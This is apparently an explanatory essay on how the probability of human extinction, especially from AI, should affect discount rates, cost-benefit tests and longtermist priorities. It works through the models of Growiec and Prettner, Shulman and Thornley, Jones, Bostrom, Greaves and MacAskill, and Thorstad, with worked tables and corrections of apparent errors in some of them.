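A permanent benefit would be worth 49.9 years of benefit at the rate implied by the tournament superforecasters' estimate, 49 at the AI experts' rate, 46 at Ord's and 32 at the Anthropic researcher's. An analyst who accepts either of the tournament's figures can ignore extinction when valuing a social programme, because the errors in any estimate of the programme's effects will be far larger than the reduction for extinction risk.

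Extinction risk matters more to people who otherwise discount the future less. An annual hazard rate of 1% reduces the value of a permanent benefit by 26% for somebody who otherwise discounts at 3%, by 34% at 2% and by 41% at 1.5%. For somebody who doesn't otherwise discount at all, it reduces the value from infinity to 99 years' worth of the benefit. People who refuse to discount for impatience, out of concern for future generations, therefore have the most reason to care about the exact hazard rate.

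### Same risk, different timing

Extinction would end every programme at once, so the hazard rate doesn't change the ranking of programmes with the same timing. Suppose one programme would prevent 100 deaths in 40 years and another would prevent 80. At an annual hazard rate of 5%, the expected numbers fall to about 12.9 and 10.3, but the first programme is still 25% better. A health ministry doesn't need to know the probability of extinction to choose between two vaccines that would take equally long to develop.

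Extinction risk can change the ranking of programmes whose benefits arrive at different times. If a third programme would prevent 60 deaths next year, it ranks above the one that would prevent 100 deaths in 40 years once the hazard rate exceeds about 1.3%. A high enough hazard rate can also make a programme fail a cost-benefit test without changing its rank. A programme that costs £40 million now and produces £1 million of benefits every year is worth £50 million at a 2% discount rate. Adding a 1% hazard rate reduces its value to £33 million, which is less than it costs.

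So far we have assumed a constant hazard rate. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade and none afterwards, as in an extreme version of the time of perils hypothesis. A benefit 50 years away then keeps 90% of its value. If the risk is 1% every year, the same benefit keeps about 61%, even though the chance of extinction in the first decade is nearly the same. At a 2% discount rate, a permanent yearly benefit is worth about 45 times the yearly benefit in the first case and 33 times in the second.

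A short period of danger also gives no reason to prefer benefits in 15 years to benefits in 50, because both come after the danger has passed and keep 90% of their value. Only benefits that arrive during the dangerous decade gain an advantage, of at most about 10%. AI risk is therefore a strong argument for quick programmes only if the risk continues for a long time or is much higher than 10%.

If the danger comes later, there is even less reason to hurry. Suppose the hazard rate is zero until 2050 and 1% a year from then on. A benefit in 2049 then keeps all its value, and one in 2076 keeps 77%.

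Most people will be unsure which hazard rate is right, and averaging the possible rates undervalues distant benefits. If somebody thinks 0.1% and 5% a year are equally likely to be the true rate, the average is 2.55%, which would leave 27% of the value of a benefit 50 years away. But the chance of surviving 50 years is 95% at the lower rate and 8% at the higher one, which averages 51% and is equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.3%. The effective rate falls over time because, if humanity is still alive in 50 years, the lower rate was probably the true one. The Treasury set a lower discount rate for benefits more than 30 years away for a similar reason, uncertainty about the future values of the terms in its formula.

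### The paradox of doom

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that if extinction risk makes the future count for less, it might also weaken the motive to prevent extinction. The paper starts from a standard model in which everyone has the same chance of dying each year, m, regardless of age. It adds a constant chance of human extinction, M, and leaves out every other reason to discount.

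A selfish person in the model doesn't care whether they die alone or with everybody else, so the value of their future is multiplied each year by (1 − M)(1 − m), where M is the annual risk of extinction and m is the annual risk of dying from other causes. A dynasty, whose members care about their descendants as much as themselves, also counts births, so its factor is (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. When births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and only 1 − M remains, because having children can make up for the death of a family member but not for extinction. A social planner who adds up the wellbeing of the whole population also arrives at 1 − M in the long run.

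Growiec and Prettner also consider the "selfish gene" view, in which a child is a partial copy of its parent. One birth then makes up for only part of one death, so ordinary mortality still causes some discounting in a stable population.

The next table applies their formulas to a benefit 40 years away. The calculations assume a stable population, an m of 1.25% (for a life expectancy of about 80 years), and a genetic weight for each child of about half its parent's.

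| Point of view | Value left if M is 0.1% | Value left if M is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | 58% | 40% |
| Selfish gene | 75% | 52% |
| Dynasty or planner | 96% | 67% |

Raising M from 0.1% to 1% cuts the value by 30% in every row. Altruism makes people more patient, but it does not reduce this percentage loss.

Growiec and Prettner infer a vicious circle from this. Preventing extinction costs money now, and most of the benefits come later. When people learn that the risk is higher than they thought, they care less about later benefits and become less willing to pay, so the risk stays high or rises further. Growiec and Prettner make an exception only for an intervention that people believe would work, since people could approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

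This is a very large exception, since hardly anyone would pay for prevention they expected to fail. The model doesn't include spending on prevention, so the paradox rests on a verbal argument about what more impatient people would do. Adding prevention to the earlier example, with a permanent yearly benefit and a 2% discount rate, shows when the argument holds. The figures below give the value of permanently lowering the hazard rate, measured in years of benefit.

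| Current hazard rate | Lower it by 0.1 percentage points | Lower it by a tenth | Remove it entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 17 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 1.1 | 36 |

The paradox holds for a small, fixed reduction in risk. Lowering the hazard rate by 0.1 percentage points is worth less than a tenth as much when the rate is 5% as when it is 0.1%, because at 5% humanity would probably not survive long after escaping extinction in one year. But removing the risk entirely is worth far more when the risk is high. Cutting the rate by a tenth of its current level is worth about the same at 5% as at 1%, and much less at 0.1%.

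The paradox also depends on the danger being permanent. If all the risk falls in the next decade, lowering the total risk by one percentage point is worth about 0.46 years of benefit, whether that risk starts at 10% or 20%. Much of the concern about AI is about a short period of danger like this, and in that case learning that the risk is higher would not make a given reduction less valuable. Prevention would also bring benefits within ten years, by making people less likely to die in that time, so even a selfish and impatient person has a reason to want it.

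The date of extinction has to be uncertain too. Growiec and Prettner find that individuals discount only for their own mortality in a version of the model where everyone knows the date. If humanity were certain to end in 2100, extinction would not reduce the value of a benefit in 2080 but would eliminate the value of one in 2101.

An analyst could still create the paradox by mistake. If a government adds 1% to its discount rate to account for extinction risk, then uses that rate to evaluate a plan for preventing extinction, it assumes that the plan fails. Mintz-Woo's first condition rules this out, because the discount may include only events whose probability the policy doesn't affect. The government can apply the 1% to the benefits of a school or a vaccine, but for a plan to make AI safer, it should compare the chances of survival with and without the plan.

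It is unclear how much extinction risk affects people's patience in practice. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which the average person discounted the future at about 33% a year, while models of the whole economy typically use about 5%. Coming to believe in a 1% annual risk of extinction would make a noticeable difference to a 5% discount rate, but hardly any to a 33% rate.

Growiec and Prettner also use the paradox to explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes. But they observe that governments mostly behave as though the risk were zero, and a government that ignores the risk cannot have become more impatient because of it. Their other explanation, that people dismiss dangers that have never happened before, fits the present neglect better. The paradox could matter later if governments came to believe in the risk but doubted that they could do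 anything about it.

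## Counting only people alive today, does preventing extinction come before social programmes?

A funder who has lowered their estimate of a poverty programme's value to account for extinction risk still has to decide whether the money would do more good preventing extinction. Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people, far more than any disease does, but the next dollar might do nothing to reduce that risk and a great deal against a smaller problem.

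### What the next dollar achieves

Funders often compare problems by their *importance* (how much harm they do), *tractability* (how far extra effort reduces them) and *neglectedness* (how little effort goes into them already). 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from an organisation that gives careers advice, uses a version of this framework. The three parts multiply together:

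good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar).

The factors stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. If no amount of effort could change the probability of extinction, tractability would be zero, and another dollar would achieve nothing however many lives were at stake. Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so a dollar usually goes further in a small field. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment) and keeping them in check if they don't (control).

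The guide ranks risks from advanced AI above every other problem, partly because it counts future generations. Someone who counts only people alive today has no reason to treat extinction as a special category. The guide points out that, on that view, a nuclear war that killed everyone would be only about 1% worse than one that killed 99% of people.

For extinction, the three factors reduce to a simpler formula:

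expected lives saved per dollar = reduction in probability × population ÷ cost.

For example, Gowers equated a cut of 0.1 percentage points in extinction risk with saving more than eight million lives (0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million). He used this figure to explain why he had joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman founded in September 2026. The 0.1-point cut was hypothetical, and Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety than mathematicians could.

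To come first, preventing extinction must save lives for less money than the best charities do. According to 80,000 Hours, the charity evaluator GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for $3,000, whereas Britain's health service and many US agencies will spend over $1 million to save a life. At $3,000 a life, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth up to about $25 billion. At $5,000, another figure often quoted for such charities, the limit is $41.5 billion.

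Counting years of life instead of lives lowers the $25 billion limit to about $17 billion, because the average person alive today has about 40 years left, while a child saved from malaria may have 60. The limit also falls if extinction would come late in the century, when many of today's people would already have died of something else. On the other hand, no charity could save 8.3 million children at $3,000 each, because malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year and the price would rise as the cheapest opportunities ran out. For very large sums, saving lives by other means therefore costs more than $3,000 a life, which raises the limit.

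A small donor can ignore that last problem. A $1 million grant saves more lives in expectation than the charity that saves a life for $3,000 if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 25 million.

### Does spending lower the risk?

Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 25 million in the chance of extinction. Researchers learned how well bed nets prevent deaths by giving them to some villages and not others and counting the deaths in each. They can't do the same with extinction, and if humanity survives the century, nobody will know whether a particular grant made the difference. An experiment can show that a training method makes an AI system less deceptive, but someone still has to judge how much this changes the chance that AI kills everyone. The method could also increase that chance, since making AI easier to control may make it more useful and speed up its development.

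An invented example shows how much depends on this judgment. Suppose the field's 1,000 people cost $200,000 each a year, and a funder doubles the field for ten years at a total cost of $2 billion. The table gives the cost per expected life saved at three estimates of extinction risk from AI: 0.38% (superforecasters in the 2022 tournament), 3% (experts in the same tournament) and 10% (the Anthropic researcher).

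| Share of the risk that the funder removes | Risk of 0.38% | Risk of 3% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | $630 | $80 | $24 |
| One hundredth | $6,300 | $800 | $240 |
| One thousandth | $63,000 | $8,000 | $2,400 |

The charity's $3,000 falls in the middle of this range. Forecasts can help a funder choose a column, but there is hardly any evidence for choosing a row. The tournament's estimates cover the period to 2100, so the figures in the first two columns are too low for a funder who counts only people alive today.

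Funders who agree on the arithmetic and on the value of every life can still disagree about how far to trust a guess. Some will keep funding bed nets, whose effects they can check, while others will accept a small chance of a very large effect.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used this figure as its *value of a statistical life* in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

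In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method to disasters that kill at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war), which combine to about 17%, or 1.85% a decade. This gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The calculation probably overstates the danger from AI, because Ord's 10% also covers outcomes that most people survive.

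They then propose a ten-year package for the US government that includes vaccines and protective equipment, a national system for detecting new pathogens in wastewater, arms-control measures, and research on AI safety and governance. The itemised costs add up to about $320 billion, and they round this up, putting the total at under $400 billion. At most $10 billion of this is for AI.

Shulman and Thornley judge that the package would lower the probability of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since at least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, this would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, a deliberately harsh assumption, reduces this to $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already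 alive, so the package passes the test even if only they are counted.

The 0.1-point figure is Shulman and Thornley's judgement rather than a measurement. They suggest that, across many worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They consider this a low bar, and it would remove only about a twentieth of the risk they estimate for the decade. They think a reduction of 0.5 points, just over a quarter of that risk, is more likely. On their cautious assumptions, the package fails a cost-benefit test that counts only present Americans if the true reduction is below about 0.08 points. With the department's main value for a life and a 3% discount rate, a reduction of 0.025 points would be enough to pass.

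The pandemic measures have better support than the rest. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens about once a century and could cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost less than that. The case for them can therefore be made without estimating the chance of something that has never happened, which the case for the AI research requires.

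Passing a government's cost-benefit test is also much easier than beating the best charities. If the package costs $400 billion and prevents five million expected deaths worldwide, it costs $80,000 per life saved. If it reduces extinction risk by 0.5 percentage points, the cost falls to $16,000. Both figures are excellent by the standards of US agencies but far above the best charities' $3,000. The package as a whole therefore deserves funding ahead of many domestic safety programmes, but a donor deciding between it and malaria prevention should fund malaria prevention.

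The AI research might do better on its own. To match the charity, $10 billion spent on it would have to lower the probability of a five-billion-death catastrophe by about 0.067 percentage points, or about 6% of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies for one decade. One could reasonably believe that $10 billion would achieve this in such a small field, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the effect of AI research separately.

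### How much of GDP?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it infected. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000).

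That is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk. To find out how much they should actually spend, Jones builds a model in which people choose between consuming their income and using it to lower a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. They care only about their own lives. In the main version, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. If n is the total spent, in years of GDP, then

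remaining risk = 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^n).

Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the avoidable risk. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across these runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%.

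These results appear to contain a mistake. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but it would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equation in the March 2025 version seems to include ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating what people give up. If it included all ten years in both calculations, the best amount in the main version would be zero, and 15.8% would be best for someone who puts the risk at 10% instead of 1%.

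Jones's basic argument still holds after this correction. People who care only about themselves should be willing to pay a great deal to remove a serious risk of death. But the answer now depends even more on how well the spending works, and Jones chose his effectiveness figures without evidence from any actual programme. He acknowledges that if the risk is low and the spending is ineffective, no spending is justified.

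The assumed effectiveness of spending is also very low for small sums. If the United States spent $10 billion, Jones's formula implies that the risk would fall by about 0.00012 percentage points, saving roughly 10,000 expected lives worldwide at $1 million each. The same $10 billion would have to reduce the risk by more than 300 times as much to match the malaria charity's cost per life saved. The formula was never fitted to spending on that scale, and anyone who thinks a small field still has cheap opportunities will find it too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars.

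For somebody who counts only people alive today, preventing extinction could plausibly come before social programmes when a project is cheap and the risk is several per cent or more. The case for moving a large share of a country's budget to this work is much weaker, because nobody knows how much the spending would reduce the risk.

### Could present suffering justify taking the risk?

Concern for people alive today is a reason to prevent extinction, but some economists and philosophers also use it to argue for accepting some risk. If advanced AI could end disease and poverty, delaying it would also cause deaths. Jones reports that his 2024 paper found that people should accept fairly large one-time risks of extinction if AI would also reduce mortality.

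Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops the argument for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The simplest version of the model offers two options: launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person lives another 40 years. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure x, launching raises life expectancy when

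(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%.

The result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The result also depends on the comparison with "never", and few people who want to slow AI down would refuse it for ever, however safe it became.

The simple model also uses only the average. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, so the same inequality would favour an AI that was certain to kill 96% of people and let the other 4% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, even though the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Bostrom adjusts later models because people value an extra decade less when they already expect a long life, but the adjustment is mild and would lower the simple model's 97% only to about 93%.

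A more realistic version lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Let p be the risk of an immediate launch, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The delay that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy is

(1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The next table applies the formula with Bostrom's death rates, which are 1 in 40 a year before the launch and 1 in 1,400 after it.

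| Risk of launching now | Risk falls by 1% of its level a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 1.6 years |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |

If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and there is an 80% chance that they would have lived to enjoy a successful launch, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of benefiting by about two points. The gain and loss nearly cancel, which is why the best delay is short. If safety work is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths, and if it is very fast, people don't need to wait long.

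Bostrom also considers a world in which safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In that case the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. In practice, a pause could backfire by pushing development into secret or military programmes, letting computing hardware build up so that progress is dangerously fast when it resumes, or turning into a permanent ban.

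People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch of superintelligence fails, and many of them could die if it is delayed. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. This assumes the new treatments would reach them. Charities can save a child for $3,000 today because many people still lack medicines and bed nets that have existed for decades. If the benefits of superintelligence reached the poor as slowly, they would bear the full risk of extinction and might die before benefiting.

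Bostrom doesn't present his results as policy advice, and he leaves out future generations. Critics doubt that readers will respect those limits. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the paper as a general case for speeding up AI development, although its calculations set aside most of the moral and practical problems. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

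### How much is extra wealth worth?

Growiec and Prettner reach almost the opposite conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They model a planner who maximises total wellbeing, discounted over time, and must choose whether to develop transformative AI. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, everyone may die immediately, but if they survive, consumption grows by as much as 30% a year. The model isn't strictly limited to people alive today, because the planner counts future consumption indefinitely, but a 3% discount rate gives the distant future little weight. With these figures, the planner would accept certain extinction after about 196 years in exchange for rapid growth until then.

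The highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept depends almost entirely on θ (theta), which measures how quickly extra money loses its value and is the same quantity as μ in the Ramsey rule.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, in line with most estimates of how people treat financial risk. (One passage in the April 2026 version gives the result as 0.0028%, but the paper's own calculations show that 0.28% is right.) The reason for the sudden drop is that wellbeing has a ceiling when θ is above 1. Their formula for it is

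wellbeing = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ),

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive. At a θ of 1.5, wellbeing can never exceed 2, however rich people become.

The acceptable risk therefore depends as much on how far people are from the ceiling as on θ. The paper's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum, which puts wellbeing at 99.5% of the ceiling. Unlimited wealth could add only half a per cent, so the planner refuses a risk of 1%. But 47,000 is an implausible multiple, since it would mean that a person who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1. If today's consumption were 50 times the minimum, the acceptable risk would be about 9%, and for somebody living on twice the minimum it would be about 49%. The model is cautious because it assumes people are already rich, and a planner who started from the position of the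 world's poorest people would accept a much larger risk.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption people should give up to make transformative AI safe if nobody can stop it. Even with θ at 1, where wellbeing has no ceiling, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. For a 1% immediate risk and a further 1% risk of extinction after 50 years, the figure is 25%. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That may well be true, but these figures assume the risk is removed with certainty, and the model doesn't estimate how much risk any real programme would remove, a gap it shares with the malaria comparison.

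Growiec and Prettner disagree with Bostrom mostly about what benefits AI could bring. They count only faster growth in consumption, from which a rich person gains little. Bostrom counts centuries of extra life, which a rich person may want as much as anybody. Growiec and Prettner agree that lower mortality would make the gamble more attractive, but they warn that AI could also raise other risks, for instance by helping people design pathogens. A person's view of the gamble should therefore depend less on economic theory than on how likely AI is to greatly extend life, and neither paper provides evidence about that.

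Both papers also describe a choice made on behalf of everyone, which is unlikely to happen. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide, and think these people may be unusually willing to take risks. In *Suicidal Compassion*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. His warning is a reason to ask whether the people who cite the interests of the sick and the poor are also counting benefits that no living person would receive. It doesn't refute Bostrom's calculation, which gives no weight to new minds of any kind.

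Ordinary health programmes also affect how long it is worth waiting for safe AI. Bostrom observes that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime. Smaller gains in life expectancy have the same effect. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, raising the average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 50 would lengthen the best delay from eight months to about two and a half years. No single programme could add ten years to everybody's life, but any programme that lowers the death rate would mean slightly fewer people die during the wait.

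## Do future generations settle the matter?

If only people alive today count, the choice between AI safety and the best malaria charities depends on a guess about how much safety work achieves. Supporters of *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, think the choice becomes much easier once future people count. They argue that extinction would prevent so many lives that even a tiny reduction in its probability does more good than a programme against poverty or disease. This conclusion also requires humanity to become fairly safe once the present danger has passed.

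### How many lives are at stake

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. It contains about 10^13 stars (a one followed by 13 zeros). If ten billion people lived around each star, the total would be 10^23. If the stars' energy instead powered computers simulating human minds, each century of delay in settling the region would prevent about 10^38 lives.

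Bostrom concluded from this argument that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed, even though it looks like a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

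In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the risk at 1 in 6, which made the argument more urgent, though he still thinks humanity is more likely than not to survive. If it does, our descendants may outnumber us by more than 100,000 to 1, according to Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term*.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare the far future with a social programme. They argue that the effects our actions will have more than about a century from now matter most, and they use three estimates of the expected number of future people. The lowest, 10^14, assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives a century. In *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, Thornley gets the same number from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. The middle estimate, 10^18, is the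 number that a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system would add. The main estimate, 10^24, relies on small chances that humanity spreads through the galaxy or creates conscious digital minds.

Greaves and MacAskill then ask how many lives $100 would save, or how many future lives it would make possible. For the near future they use bed nets, at $4,000 per life saved.

| Use of $100 | If 10^14 future people | If 10^18 | If 10^24 |
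|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing extreme pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and they assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The $1 billion would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. At that rate, $100 would lower it by at least 1 in a trillion, which would save at least 100 lives in expectation if 10^14 are at stake.

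On the lowest population estimate, AI safety is the only one of the three that beats bed nets. It also has the weakest evidence, since Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard data on what AI safety spending achieves. But that spending could be 4,000 times less effective than they guess and still match bed nets.

### Does a life that never begins count as a loss?

The *total view* in population ethics ranks outcomes by adding up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Creating a happy person is then as good as adding the same amount of wellbeing to an existing person's life, and extinction removes from the total the wellbeing of everyone who would have lived afterwards.

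*Person-affecting views* hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist are not worse off for it, so extinction is bad only for the people it kills or whose lives it spoils. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take some 40 years from each of the roughly six billion people then alive, which he put in the "same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, the huge number of people who might live in the future doesn't affect which project should take priority, so the choice depends on what each project achieves for present people.

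Both views have uncomfortable implications. On the total view, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Strict person-affecting views have trouble with climate change, because a climate policy affects who meets whom, and so which children are born. Most people alive in 2200 after a weak policy would never have existed after a strong one, so the weak policy did not make them worse off. Greaves and MacAskill think strict views clearly get climate policy wrong. Wider person-affecting views avoid the problem by comparing how well people live in each outcome, even if they are different people. On these views, the weak policy can be wrong even if the absence of future people is no loss.

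Wilkinson suspects that every moral theory that rejects longtermism has worse drawbacks than accepting it would, and considers factual objections more promising. Someone who finds it obvious that nobody owes it to possible people to bring them into existence may weigh those drawbacks differently.

Greaves and MacAskill also offer an argument that doesn't need the total view. Advanced AI might leave a huge population alive under a permanent dictatorship, or fill space with conscious machines whose lives go badly. There would be many future beings either way, and on most moral views it is better for them to live well. This is a good reason to work on AI, but because it concerns existential catastrophes that leave somebody alive, it gives a person-affecting theorist no extra reason to prevent extinction.

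The longtermist case also requires people not to discount wellbeing merely because it comes later. At 0.5% a year, HM Treasury's discount rate for impatience, an endless series of equally good years is worth only about 200 times as much as the present year.

### Thorstad's result

A long future adds little to the case if humanity is unlikely to reach it. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this problem in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a model that Ord had used. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, that the risk of extinction is r in every century, and that nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

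v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which add up to v/r. The gain is

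f × r × v/r = f × v.

Cutting this century's extinction risk by 10% has the same value whether r is high or low. A higher r means the cut prevents more risk this century, but humanity is also likely to die out sooner afterwards, and the two effects balance exactly. If r is 20%, the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, a gain of a tenth of a century. If r is 2%, it adds 0.2 points to the chance of reaching a future worth 50 centuries, which is the same gain.

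A tenth of a century of human life is an enormous benefit, equal to a billion lives if ten billion people live each century, but it is no longer astronomical. Most projects would also cut the risk by far less than 10%. A cut of one trillionth would be worth about a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty could do more good.

Greaves and MacAskill's comparison favors AI safety by much less in this model. They assume that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the total risk is 20% in every century, survival is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives, so the money saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. Bed nets cost $4,000 per life saved, so AI safety is still better, but by a factor of two instead of 4,000. Since the 1 in 100,000 was a guess, a factor of two is weak evidence that AI safety saves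 more lives per dollar.

Reducing the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher, as in *The Paradox of Doom*. A reduction of one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century if r is 20%, and half a century if r is 2%. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five ninths of a century when r is 20%, which is too little to support the longtermist case.

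Growth in value makes a bigger difference. Thorstad considers futures in which later centuries are better because more people are alive or people live better lives. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the original 10% cut is worth half a century at a 20% risk. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If it grows with the cube, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction, the cut is worth about 60. If each century is at least 25% better than the one before, the expected value of the future is infinite even at a 20% risk.

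Thorstad thinks such rapid growth cannot continue indefinitely. Income per person growing at 2.1% a year would exceed $10^100 within 110 centuries, and a person with a million times as much money is not a million times as happy. This is a good argument against assuming endless exponential growth. Cubic growth is harder to dismiss, although Thorstad points out that population forecasts show a decline and that space settlement would have to begin soon. The modest gains in the basic model therefore depend on slow growth in value as well as on constant risk.

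### Will the danger pass?

Most people who worry about AI don't expect a 20% risk in every century. Many accept the time of perils hypothesis, under which preventing extinction is far more valuable. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century then gives us an expected 1,000 more centuries. The same 10% cut in this century's risk adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, for an expected gain of 20 centuries, which is 200 times the gain under constant risk.

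The next table applies Thorstad's formula to other cases. The risk is 20% a century for as long as the danger lasts, and somebody cuts this century's risk by 10%. The results are in centuries of value.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
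| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 0.1 |

(In the text of the paper, Thorstad gives 160 centuries for a danger of two centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%. The formula and the paper's own table give 16.)

The period of danger has to be short, and the risk after it has to be very low. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate assumes a million years of survival, which requires an average extinction risk of about 0.01% a century. Even this estimate therefore relies on a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis, or on a small chance of a still safer future.

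The risk may not fall that far. Thorstad expects technology to keep advancing, so if new technology makes the present dangerous, the future could be even more dangerous.

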